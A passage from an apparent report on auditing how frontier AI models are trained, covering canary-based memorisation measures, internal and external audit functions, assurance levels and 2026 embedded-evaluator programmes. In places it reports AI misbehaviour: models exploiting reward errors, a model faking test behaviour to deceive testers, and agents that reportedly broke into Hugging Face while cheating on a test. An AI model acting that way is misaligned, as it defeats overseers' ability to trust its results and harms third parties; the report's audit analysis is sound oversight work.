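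The obvious solution is to test checkpoints from several stages. This need not delay training, because an auditor can test saved checkpoints later if the developer keeps them. Mökander and colleagues do not include checkpoints in their audit trail. They do acknowledge that the stages of development overlap in messy ways, and that the makers of open models may keep retraining and re-uploading them, which makes it hard to say when to audit.

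### Measuring memorised training data

Exposure, one of the measures that Mökander and colleagues recommend for information security, is directly connected with training. Carlini, Liu and colleagues introduced it in *The Secret Sharer* (2018) to find out whether a model had memorised rare details from its training data, such as somebody's credit card number, that it did not need for its task.

The method begins before training. The tester takes a sentence such as "The random number is", adds nine random digits, and plants the result in the training data. Carlini and colleagues call this planted sentence a canary. After training, the tester calculates the probability that the model assigns to the canary and to the same sentence with every other nine-digit number. The tester then ranks all the candidates from most to least probable and calculates:

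exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

There are a billion possible nine-digit numbers. If the canary ranks first among them, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 29.9 bits. Exposure falls to about 19.9 bits at rank 1,000, 1 bit in the middle of the list, and 0 in last place.

Each additional bit halves the number of guesses needed by an attacker who guesses in order of probability. The attacker would need about half a billion guesses on average to find the number without the model, but only one with a model that ranks the number first.

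In one of their experiments, Carlini and colleagues planted the number 281265017 in a collection of financial news and trained a small model on it. The planted number ranked first and, according to the probabilities they report, was about 15 times as likely as the runner-up, which differed from it by a single digit. The model was much smaller than the collection, so it could not have memorised the whole text, and they had not trained it for too long. They found that memorisation began early in training and that stopping early did not prevent it. Differential privacy did prevent it, but made the model somewhat less useful.

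Exposure also provides something close to an effect check without a second training run, because it compares the planted number with others the tester could have planted instead. The tester chose the number at random, so if planting it had made no difference, it would have had only a one in a billion chance of ranking first.

Planting canaries is a problem under Mökander and colleagues' timetable. They say that the auditor needs access to the model and its training corpus, but an auditor who arrives after pre-training is too late to plant any. Carlini and colleagues recommend training a separate test model in exactly the same way, which is impractical for the largest models. The auditor would instead have to add canaries before the real training run, or rely on ones the developer had planted. It would also be sensible not to tell the developer what the auditor's canaries are, and to confirm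 that the developer's filters have not removed them.

Exposure has no general pass mark because its maximum depends on the number of candidates. A score of 30 bits is nearly the maximum for a nine-digit number but well below it for a longer secret. For a canary of eight words from a vocabulary of 267,735, the maximum is about 144 bits, and Carlini and colleagues took that value as a sign that an attacker could extract the canary. Another of their models reached 60 bits on a random sequence of words, which was not enough for extraction. A 40-bit limit would therefore fail this second model but pass one that had completely memorised a nine-digit number.

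Carlini and colleagues also tested Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails. They planted some canaries once and others up to 10,000 times among about a billion sequences. The rarest canaries had negligible exposure. Even those planted 10,000 times reached only about 10 bits, which put them in roughly the top thousandth of candidates. Carlini and colleagues judged this far too low for extraction. That judgement is reasonable, but someone would need to turn it into a rule before an auditor could apply it.

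Such a rule could be as short as "The auditor plants 100 random nine-digit numbers once each before pre-training, and in the released model at most one may have an exposure of 10 bits or more." If a model had memorised none of the numbers, each would have about a one in 1,000 chance of reaching 10 bits, and the model would fail by bad luck in fewer than one audit in 200. The rule would also have to specify how to calculate exposure. Ranking a billion candidates is slow, so Carlini and colleagues offer two approximations, one of which can produce values above the true maximum.

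A result from pre-training may not hold for the released model. When Carlini and colleagues tracked a canary during training, its exposure jumped after the model trained on it, then fell as the model trained on other text. Post-training could weaken old memories in the same way, and it can also add new ones. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies exposure to supervised fine-tuning by planting secret codes in the examples. The researchers check whether the model writes out the code and compare the code's likelihood with that of other codes. This comparison can reveal slight memorisation even when the model never writes the code out. According to *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), a study of models that predict people's movements, exposure has also influenced audits of production systems.

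### Valid measures and missing auditors

A measure has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. Mökander and colleagues regard this as one of the main difficulties with model audits, since people disagree about what qualities such as truthfulness and robustness mean. The TruthfulQA benchmark, for example, has 817 questions in 38 subject areas and gives a percentage score. Two auditors who ran it the same way should get similar results, so a developer could easily turn it into a checkable criterion by setting a minimum score. But a model with a high score might still be unreliable in a specialised field, and developers who aim for a particular score may raise it without making the model more truthful.

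Exposure is easier to define, but it has a similar problem. It measures how well the model would help an attacker who can rank many candidates, not how often ordinary users will see a secret. In the experiment with 281265017, the canary as a whole ranked first, but the most likely digit to follow "The random number is" was 0, so someone who let the model finish the sentence would probably not have seen the planted number. A criterion would therefore have to state whether it is meant to stop determined attackers or prevent accidental disclosure.

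Mökander and colleagues think auditors should not wait for philosophers to agree on what truth is. They point out that courts distinguish truth from falsehood every day using working definitions. This is sensible, but someone still has to choose the definitions, and in 2023 no institution had that job for language models.

There was also no established body of auditors. Mökander and colleagues consider private firms, government agencies, industry bodies, non-profit organisations and international organisations. A private firm may innovate quickly, but it may become too lenient because it depends on the developer for business. A government agency would be more independent and consistent, but slower, and other countries might not accept its judgement. They leave the choice open, but warn that claims that a system has passed an audit are difficult to verify without clear institutions.

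"Auditing large language models: a three-layered approach" also acknowledges that audits cannot address some effects of AI, such as translators losing their jobs to a model that works exactly as intended. Governance audits are practical only while few organisations can train large models, because auditors could not visit thousands of them.

### Audits for users of different ages

Mökander and colleagues expected their approach to be useful for other generative systems, and Mökander and co-authors later published a version for generative AI. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) consider whom such audits should protect, and argue that developers test their systems as if every user were a typical adult. They present their work as an addition to the layered audits and to SMACTR because it specifies what auditors must cover. Like Mökander and colleagues, they place the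 audit outside the company.

Williams and Scurrell divide life into six stages, from early childhood to the years after 65. They then consider five factors that affect how easily a system's behaviour turns into harm:

- how well the user understands what the system is;
- how easily the user can stop using it;
- whether the user is still learning a skill that the system performs for them;
- how much authority the user has to act on its answers;
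- how likely the system is to replace human company.

A false answer may do little harm to a child with no money to spend, but great harm to a finance manager who can authorise a large payment. Four of the five factors are high after 65, more than at any other stage.

The stages and factors form a matrix, and Williams and Scurrell define coverage as the share of its cells that have an assigned test, a baseline and a threshold for escalating a problem. They recommend this figure to regulators, buyers and insurers. It could support a useful record check, since the auditor only has to see whether each item exists. But they do not define a cell precisely, so an auditor could count all 30 combinations of the six stages and five factors, or only the 15 that they mark as elevated. A developer with complete entries for ten of those 15 and no others would have coverage of 33% by the first count and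 67% by the second. Construct validity is also a difficulty here, and Williams and Scurrell say that researchers still need to validate the five factors.

Their framework covers only a system's behaviour and outputs, even though some of the harms they describe may begin in training. For example, they propose measuring how long users take to end a session. If teenagers find it hard to leave a companion app, its developer may have rewarded long conversations during training, or lonely teenagers might talk for hours to any friendly chatbot. The session times could be the same in both cases, so an auditor would have to examine the reward and compare versions of the model trained with and without it to find out which explanation is right.

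## What would an internal audit department at a frontier developer examine?

Banks, listed companies and public bodies usually have an internal audit department, which tells the board whether the organisation's controls work. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argued that frontier developers should have one too. He uses "internal audit" to mean a permanent function that examines the company's risk management and reports to the board. Raji and colleagues use the term more broadly, since any team inside the company could audit a product under SMACTR.

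### Schuett's case for the function

Schuett starts from the Three Lines Model, the Institute of Internal Auditors' scheme for dividing up responsibility for risk. The first line is the people who make and sell the product and remain responsible for its risks. At a frontier developer, this would include the engineers who train models. The second line supports and challenges the first, as a safety or compliance team might. Internal auditors are the third line. They take no part in running the company, so they can judge the work of the other two.

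Most board directors work part-time and depend for information on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer can report how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, tells the board how much to trust that report.

Schuett gives four reasons why a developer's own tests might mislead its board. The developer may never test for some capabilities. Laboratory results may not carry over to real use. The people who test a model during training are often the people building it, who have reason to play down bad results. Most tests measure only behaviour, which a model capable of deceiving its testers could fake. Auditors could examine how the company chooses its tests, sit in on discussions of the results, and find out whether staff follow the company's safety framework or only meet its formal requirements. These checks are worthwhile,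 but they mostly concern the testing of models, and Schuett says little about how auditors would examine training itself.

When he wrote, no frontier developer appeared to have an internal audit function, though he had only public information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 0% for internal audit because the framework did not mention any. By July 2026, OpenAI was recruiting for an audit team it intended to build "from the ground up". According to its job advertisement for a *Cybersecurity & Technology Audit Leader*, the successful candidate will oversee model governance and the provenance and quality of data, and will assess evidence such as system logs and code repositories. The advertisement does not mention rewards or reinforcement learning, but it may not list everything the team will audit, and someone who can read the code repositories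 may well be able to read the reward code. A second advertisement, for an *Operations & Compliance Audit Leader*, covers matters such as treasury, tax and payroll.

In September 2026, six firms signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each firm is to have an internal team that checks whether its controls work and a board committee that receives the team's reports. The accord specifies no single testing method.

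### Three levels of audit

Schuett left open how a developer would set up the function and what it would do from day to day. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, by Gomez, Buick and colleagues (December 2025), addresses both questions. In their proposal, auditors start from a register of risks. For each serious risk, they trace the steps that could lead to harm, identify the controls along the way, and choose which controls to audit. The board then approves the audit plan.

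Gomez and colleagues sort the possible audits into three levels, and compare each with a combination of all three:

| Level | What the auditors examine | Cost | Friction with releases | How fast assurance decays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Capabilities, behaviour and safeguards such as refusals | High | High | Fast |
| System | Access controls, monitoring, protection of the parameters, incident response | Medium | Medium | At a medium rate |
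| Governance | Who decides, who oversees them, and how staff raise concerns | Low | Low | Slowly |
| Combined | All of these | High | Medium | Slowly |

Model-level audits examine the source of the danger directly, but they need scarce specialists and can delay a release. System-level audits can establish whether the company would notice a jailbreak (a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards), but not how often jailbreaks succeed. Governance audits are cheap and their findings stay valid for a long time, but a company can have good paperwork and still work badly in practice. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, yet it failed to patch known vulnerabilities.

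The ratings for decay make sense for tests of behaviour, since people keep inventing new jailbreaks, but they fit training less well. If an auditor establishes which data went into a completed training run, that finding remains true for as long as anyone uses the model, though it doesn't apply to the next run.

At the model level, Gomez and colleagues want auditors to examine whether training has "meaningfully constrained dangerous capabilities", which would require an effect check. But none of the three audits in their sample plan covers how the developer trained the main model. Auditors spend 100 days on tests for dangerous cyber capabilities, 100 on safety classifiers (separate programs that block harmful outputs) and 80 on incident response. They would see the training data for the classifiers.

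Whoever writes the risk register largely decides whether anyone audits training. The sample register lists five risks, including theft of a model's parameters and misuse by outsiders, and none has a fault in training as its listed cause. If the company added "the model learns to exploit errors in its rewards", the same method would lead the auditors to examine the graders and reward models.

### Staffing and frequency

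A developer can hire its own auditors, outsource the work, or have an internal head of audit bring in outside specialists. Staff auditors know the systems, can track a fix over many months, and don't need to send sensitive data outside the company. But outsiders may see their reports as the company grading its own work. An engineer who moves into audit may also check controls they designed, unless the company imposes a waiting period.

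An outside firm hired to do internal audit can start quickly and knows how other companies do things, but it knows less about the developer's technology and may also hope to sell the developer consulting. A company can change this arrangement later. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 but did most of it in-house by 2024.

Gomez and colleagues favour the shared arrangement, partly because the head of audit can keep the most sensitive material inside the company. They cite a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and did not directly inspect the sensitive evidence. The same arrangement could work badly for auditing rewards, because the staff auditor might miss a flaw in a grader's code that the outside specialist,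 who never sees the code, could have recognised.

Companies in most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear roughly every 110 days, so about three would come out between yearly audits. Auditing everything each quarter would keep the findings current, but the same engineers would have to keep providing interviews and documents. They would reserve quarterly audits for the riskiest areas and for the period after a serious incident. For unexpected problems, they suggest rapid reviews, which provide weaker assurance and still take six to eight weeks, between a third and a half of the time between releases.

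The remaining option is continuous auditing, in which software checks controls as work proceeds. Gomez and colleagues recommend it mainly for system-level controls, and note that somebody then has to audit the software. Continuous auditing could also suit training, because a program could alert the auditors whenever an engineer changes the reward code during a run, though the auditors would still need a rule for which changes matter.

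### Access to sensitive material

Professional standards say that internal auditors should have unrestricted access to the records, systems and people they need. Gomez and colleagues divide this information into four types, borrowed from earlier work on outside reviews of safety frameworks:

- structural information, such as organisation charts, policies and board minutes;
- procedural information, such as system documentation and written procedures;
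- operational information, such as interviews and incident records;
- technical information, such as model parameters, logs, test results and training procedures.

Auditors can learn what a company intends from the first two types, but they need the others to find out what it does. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, where auditors found that staff systematically failed to follow written procedures.

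Technical information is the most useful for auditing training and the most dangerous to leak, because anyone who stole a model's parameters could run the model without safeguards. Gomez and colleagues propose that generalist auditors read policies on ordinary company systems, while technical auditors work in a "clean room". This computing environment has no outside network connection, clipboard or way to export data, and the company logs everything auditors do in it. For the most sensitive material, auditors might have to visit a secure room at headquarters.

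A developer can also limit how long an auditor has access and how many queries the auditor may make. OpenAI did this when Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined the hidden reasoning of two OpenAI models. Such limits are reasonable, but they need to leave the auditor enough time and queries to examine the sample that a criterion requires. For example, an auditor who may open 50 training examples a day will take 20 days to read 1,000.

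### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditors' access to evidence affects how firmly they can state a conclusion. They give reasonable assurance when they have enough appropriate evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, and limited assurance when they have done less work or seen less evidence. Gomez and colleagues think that auditors who cannot see technical information, even in a clean room, should offer only limited assurance and explain how the lack of access affects their conclusions. These two grades are separate from the four AI Assurance Levels that *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes for outside auditors.

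Auditors distinguish between whether a control is well designed (design effectiveness) and whether it works in practice (operating effectiveness). If a policy requires engineers to filter every fine-tuning dataset, an auditor can judge the design from the policy and the filter's specification, but needs logs from the actual runs to judge whether the control operates effectively.

This distinction works well for controls such as access restrictions, because a competent auditor can predict from the design whom they will keep out. The effect of a reward is harder to predict. Engineers can write a reward that looks sensible, apply it faithfully in every run, and still get a model that has learnt to exploit it. Auditors often judge other controls from documents, but they may need an experiment to judge the design of a training step, which makes that judgement an effect check.

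### What the evidence table asks of training

Gomez and colleagues include an appendix table of 13 kinds of evidence for reasonable assurance, from board minutes to incident reports, each with an example control test. They call the table illustrative. Six rows concern training, three under data governance and three under model development. The last two columns below are original to this report.

| Evidence | Example control test, shortened | Kind of check | What the pass condition leaves out |
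|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | Trace worrying outputs back to their source content and validate the filters | Artefact and procedure | How many outputs to trace, and what counts as the source of one |
| Privacy impact assessments | Verify that the company handled requests, such as for erasure, on time | Procedure | Whether deleting the data is enough once a model has trained on it |
| Filtering logs | Confirm that filters removed known kinds of harmful content | Procedure, or artefact if the auditor samples the data | How much harmful content may remain, and in which dataset |
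| Checkpoints | Verify that the deployed model is the one that passed through safety evaluation | Artefact | Whether a compressed copy counts as the same model |
| Change logs | Look for unauthorised or undocumented changes that could introduce vulnerabilities or backdoors | Record and procedure | Who may approve a change, and how many changes to review |
| Intermediate bias tests | Look for early signs of unfairness and verify that staff dealt with them before deployment | Procedure, or artefact if the auditor reruns the tests | How large a gap matters, and what counts as dealing with it |

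The criterion for checkpoints comes closest to being checkable. An auditor can compute a cryptographic hash of the evaluated model file and another of the deployed one. A hash is a short fingerprint that would almost certainly change if even one parameter did, so if the two match, the company deployed the model it evaluated. However, developers often compress a model before deployment, which changes the hash, so the criterion should say whether evaluators must test the compressed version. A match also doesn't show how the developer trained the model.

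The privacy test refers to a legal deadline, so two auditors should agree on whether the company met it. But the evidence listed in the row, an impact assessment, would not show this, because it describes how a company plans to use personal data. The auditor would need a log of people's requests to find out how quickly staff answered them.

Filtering logs list only what the filter caught, so the auditor has to sample the filtered dataset to find out what it missed. The auditor also needs a maximum acceptable amount of missed material to compare the result with.

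Tracing a worrying output back to the training data does not always show what effect the data had on the model's behaviour. Sometimes the auditor will find a document that the model has copied word for word. More often, the model will have combined many documents, and finding one that resembles the output does not show that it was the cause, because the model might have produced the same output without it.

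Auditors would learn more from the bias test if they compared checkpoints from before and after the engineers tried to correct an unfairness. This would show whether the gap narrowed, but only an effect check could show whether the correction was responsible, and none of the six tests includes one.

### A missing row for reinforcement learning

The table has no row for reward functions, preference data or reinforcement learning environments. Some of this material might appear in the change logs, since graders are usually code. But there the auditor checks whether somebody approved and documented each change, so a grader that has rewarded the wrong thing since its first approved version would pass.

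The following row uses the same format as the table by Gomez and colleagues, but is this reference's own draft. The numbers are examples.

| Phase | Example evidence | Information type | Description | Example control test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model development | Grader code, reward models, preference ratings, task environments and scored attempts | Technical | The files that determined rewards in the final reinforcement learning run behind the released model, with their hashes, the written task descriptions and rating instructions, and a log of the model's attempts and scores | Match the files' hashes to those in the run's log. Draw 400 attempts at random from the top-scoring tenth. Two trained reviewers judge separately whether each attempt did what the instructions asked, and a third settles disagreements. The run passes if every hash matches and at most 4 attempts did not. |

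The test combines a procedure check of whether the run used the approved files with an artefact check of whether high scores went to good work. Four hundred attempts are enough to detect a serious fault. A run would pass fewer than one time in 100 if 3% of its top-scoring attempts had earned their reward improperly, and more than 99 times in 100 if only 0.25% had. The result depends more on chance at rates between these, and a run with a true rate of exactly 1% would pass about 63% of the time.

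The work is feasible for short tasks. If each reviewer needs 15 minutes per attempt, the first two need a total of 200 hours, or 25 working days. That is a quarter of the time Gomez and colleagues allot to each model-level audit in their sample plan. Attempts in which a model worked for hours on a large program would take far longer to read. The reviewers could use another model to help, but somebody would have to check its judgements too.

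The developer must also have kept the training attempts. Gomez and colleagues describe a hypothetical finding in which a company deleted the context of user conversations before anyone could investigate an incident, and a developer could delete training attempts in the same way. Before the run starts, the auditors should therefore agree on what the developer will keep.

A reward could pass this test and still be flawed. The sample includes only high-scoring attempts, so the reviewers would miss correct work that the grader rejected. They also would not learn how much any faulty rewards had changed the model. Measuring that would require an effect check comparing the faulty grader with a corrected one.

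### Access, independence and time

Staff auditors are better placed than outsiders to run a test like this. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that people from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". According to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one safety researcher complained that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. A staff auditor with the access that professional standards call for would not have to ask to speak to people, and could also follow a training run from week to week and request a checkpoint before somebody deleted it.

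The drawback is that internal auditors depend on their employer. Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence them, regardless of formal reporting lines, and he considers outside auditors an important complement. He also suggests that internal audit could be a contact point for whistleblowers, letting them report a danger to someone independent of management without taking secrets out of the company.

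Events at OpenAI in 2026 illustrate both the need for such a channel and the reasons to doubt it. Three safety researchers dismissed by the company wrote to members of its board asking for independent audits, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın işten çıkardığı araştırmacılardan yapay zekada güvenlik denetimi çağrısı*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, but two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report reprinted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes their account. None of the three was an internal auditor, and an audit department might have given them a safer way to raise their concerns. But auditors are employees too, and one of the researchers said his former colleagues had become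 afraid to speak. Giving the board sole power to dismiss the head of audit would help.

An internal audit department may find expertise harder to get than access. Schuett found few people who knew both AI and internal audit, and thought developers should train some AI specialists in auditing and some auditors in AI. OpenAI asks for at least 12 years' experience in cybersecurity, technology audit or a related field, but will accept a candidate who can show they learn quickly about machine learning risks. Someone with that background could compare hashes and approvals from the first day, but would need help to recognise a reward that a model could exploit.

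Release schedules put pressure on even a capable audit team. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Schuett thinks it plausible that internal auditors would have found flaws in some of the methods, and that correcting them could have delayed the release by weeks or months. He considers such a delay good for society and possibly for the company, but managers facing a competitor's launch may disagree. The length of the delay depends partly on when the auditors start. Fixing a fault in a grader may take a few hours of programming if they find it before the training run, but if they find it a week before launch, the people who set their deadlines have to choose between retraining the model and releasing it with the fault.

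## What would outside auditors of frontier developers examine?

Internal auditors report to the board, so customers and governments have to take the company's word for what the auditors found. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose that independent outsiders also examine frontier developers, using information the companies do not publish. Brundage leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that works on how to carry out such audits.

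### Claims and standards

In a frontier AI audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, the auditor verifies the developer's claims about the safety and security of its systems, and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Suppose a developer says it trained no model on its users' private messages. The auditor can verify this by looking for such messages in the training data. Whether a developer may train on private messages at all depends on a standard, which could come from a law, industry best practice or the company's own policy.

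Verification alone would let a company pass by claiming very little. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a developer whose only claim is that it thought about safety before deploying a system. Evaluation against standards is supposed to catch this, but they found few substantive standards in existing regulations, which generally require a company to have some kind of safety policy but specify little about its content. They also found that companies' claims were often too vague to verify, which is one reason outsiders had mostly measured models.

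They want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended system behaviour, information security failures, and harms that develop as people use AI, such as emotional dependence. They checked this list against the 300 most recent entries in the public AI Incident Database. The list covered every incident that involved a frontier system and caused very significant harm.

### Why the audit covers the whole company

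Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor is right about one model but misleads people about the company that made it. Developers run many models at once, including research versions, models adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who finds the public chatbot well controlled might never see a riskier model that only employees use. The proposed audit therefore includes models that a company deploys internally.

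The same mistake can happen in other ways. The company might relax a filter after the audit without changing the model. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat might still help with them when working as an agent that uses many tools in succession. A company might guard its public service well but leave its training computers exposed to theft or sabotage.

The auditors would therefore examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. Hardware records help auditors check training because a large training run occupies many chips for a long time. If the chips were busy for six weeks and the company declares only four weeks of work, the auditor should ask what the chips did in the other two. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of bookkeeping compute accounting, and concede that it is technically hard to do well.

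A wider audit may be less precise. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel of Stanford University warns that moving from testing a model to testing a system, and then several agents together, adds sources of variation to the result. This is a serious problem for tests of behaviour, but less so for questions such as whether the company conducted an undeclared training run, because inspecting more of its computers makes the answer more reliable.

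### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in the audit's conclusions. The levels don't measure how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are poor.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees of training | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
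| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Answers from several checkpoints or variants, and the company's statements about its training processes | Most of what the company says |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training logs, part of the training data, and records of how the company allocated its computing power | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
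| AAL-3, high | Several years | The training data, detailed logs, full access to all models, and major training runs as they happen | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, with logs that reveal tampering and inspections at short notice | That nobody has found an evasion method unknown to the designers of the checks |

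At AAL-1, an auditor might discover dangerous capabilities that appear in standard tests, or an obvious gap between a company's policies and its other documents. Interviews cover the company's structure and reporting lines. At AAL-2, auditors also interview staff in several departments about how they make decisions in practice, and repeat some of the company's own tests. They can expose negligence or selective reporting, but might miss a hidden training run. An AAL-3 audit should reveal most concealment, including large undisclosed runs. An AAL-4 audit should reveal even fairly small ones, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments might need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

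They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. That second group could include, for example, any company that had, within the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best. They considered AAL-1 already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it. They thought AAL-3 would be very difficult at best and AAL-4 was not yet feasible. Their tentative dates for these two levels, early and late 2027, depended on significant investment beginning soon.

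The higher levels pose three technical problems. First, an auditor can study everything the company provides without knowing what is missing. Second, auditors need information that the company has good reason to protect. Third, a small change can make their conclusions obsolete almost at once. Brundage and colleagues hope that cryptographic records of training will help with all three. They also suggest simpler measures, such as paying whistleblowers and placing auditors inside the company.

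### What access to training would achieve

In December 2025, Brundage and colleagues reported that outside evaluators rarely, if ever, saw training data or even basic documentation of training, so even AAL-2 would have been a large change.

At AAL-1, an auditor who compares several checkpoints might see that a model became more deceptive between two of them. To find out why, the auditor would have to rely solely on the developer's statements about what it did between those checkpoints.

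The samples at AAL-2 would help, but an auditor can easily miss a fault that affects only a few training runs. Suppose a developer made a model in 50 runs of various sizes, and two used a faulty grader. An auditor who examines the logs of five runs chosen at random has about an 81% chance of missing both faulty runs. If the developer chooses the five runs, it could exclude both. A contract for an AAL-2 audit should therefore specify who chooses the sample, and perhaps require the auditor to examine every run above a certain size.

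Brundage and colleagues list more than 30 types of information that a company could give its auditors, including training procedures, design decisions, checkpoint histories and records of training runs. The list has no entry for reward functions, graders or people's ratings of answers. They say the list is not exhaustive, and an auditor could argue that rewards are part of the training procedure. At AAL-3, the auditor could demand all three missing items anyway, because it may examine any system or process. At AAL-2, it would be safer to name these items in the contract.

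An auditor with all these files would still need criteria for judging them. Brundage and colleagues give an example of a conclusion at each of the four levels, and only two concern training. At AAL-3, the auditor confirms that there were no undisclosed runs above an agreed size, which would be easy to check once somebody had named a number. At AAL-4, the auditor confirms that the developer kept to agreed restrictions on fine-tuning for dangerous capabilities. Both conclusions apply criteria about which training took place, so a developer could meet both and still reward its model for the wrong things.

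Auditors could write some criteria themselves. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to define what counts as success or failure. They also recommend preregistration, in which the auditor commits to questions, measures and criteria before seeing the results. For example, an auditor could commit to a 1% limit on improperly rewarded attempts before a reinforcement learning run. Another auditor might choose 3%, so readers could not compare two developers just by whether each passed.

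Under the proposal, training runs can also prompt a review. Reviewers would test whether the company applied its controls and whether its decisions about risk were appropriate. A procedure check can settle whether the controls were applied. But two competent auditors could easily disagree about whether a decision was appropriate, and the proposal does not specify how to decide.

### Auditing a company against its own framework

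Many developers have already written some criteria in safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. By May 2025, 12 companies had published one. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that outsiders check whether companies follow these frameworks. Anthropic and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, had already promised to commission such reviews.

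Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews, which check whether a company followed its framework, from adequacy reviews, which check whether following it would control the risk. They expect compliance reviews to make companies follow their frameworks more closely, partly because employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. Employees may also tell a reviewer about problems they have not reported to senior management.

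The proposed review has three versions. In the minimalist version, one of the four largest accounting firms reads documents about the company's structure and intentions and compares them with the framework as written. The company publicly acknowledges that a review took place and doesn't have to delay anything if the reviewer finds a breach. In the most comprehensive version, the accountants work with specialists every 12 months and can use technical sources such as monitoring systems and code. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. Only reviewers in the most comprehensive version are likely to see much evidence of how a model was trained.

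Reviewers who check compliance can only hold a company to its own promises. For example, two developers might give reviewers the same access. One promises to test each model for dangerous capabilities before release. The other also promises that two engineers will search every grader for exploitable errors before a reinforcement learning run. The first company uses a badly flawed grader in every run but complies because it has done all its tests. The second skips one search out of 20 and receives a finding of nonconformity, although its training was much more careful. A company that wants a good result from a compliance review therefore has some reason to promise less.

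Homewood and colleagues suggest turning a framework into specific controls that the reviewer can check one by one. This works well for a promise to test a model every six months. If the promise is only to train models responsibly, the reviewer has to make up most of the control. Agreeing on the controls in advance would be fairer, as with preregistration.

Some companies also define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have released. A training practice that was unacceptable in March might become acceptable in April because another company released a riskier model in between. The reviewer would need to know about both companies to reach a finding.

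Brundage and colleagues avoid part of this problem by including laws and best practices among the standards. An auditor could then criticise a company for omitting something that its competitors do. If nobody has written down good practice for designing rewards, the auditor would have to rely on professional judgement.

### The embedded evaluators of 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, which was more than most evaluators had ever had. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged the same. The White House accord later that month included a promise to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, NPR reported.

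These promises followed several incidents. In one, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught this incident, because it happened much earlier in development.

Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic said evaluators would be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how it builds and deploys models. Anthropic acknowledged that standards for access, reporting and funding remained unsettled.

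OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will conduct two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
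- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will analyse models during training runs.
- Transluce, a non-profit research organisation, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests after training.

OpenAI said that assessors would receive checkpoints, source code, training data and technical documentation, depending on what each evaluation needs. One assessor, Apollo Research, will have six staff working inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They may see the results of reinforcement learning runs, including rewards and the available records of the model's reasoning, and may query intermediate checkpoints, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which cites TechCrunch.

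This is much better access to rewards than anything on Brundage and colleagues' list guarantees, but in other respects it falls well short of AAL-3. Apollo may investigate only agreed claims about specific models over specific periods. It may speak only with employees whom OpenAI selects, although Apollo can suggest people. OpenAI may withhold information when providing it is technically infeasible, or to protect security or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad for the company.

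Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. He seems right, since an employee can usually ask a colleague a question without first putting their name forward for approval. He hopes the pilot will lead to the broader arrangement, and Apollo also calls it a first step.

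### From an agreed claim to a criterion

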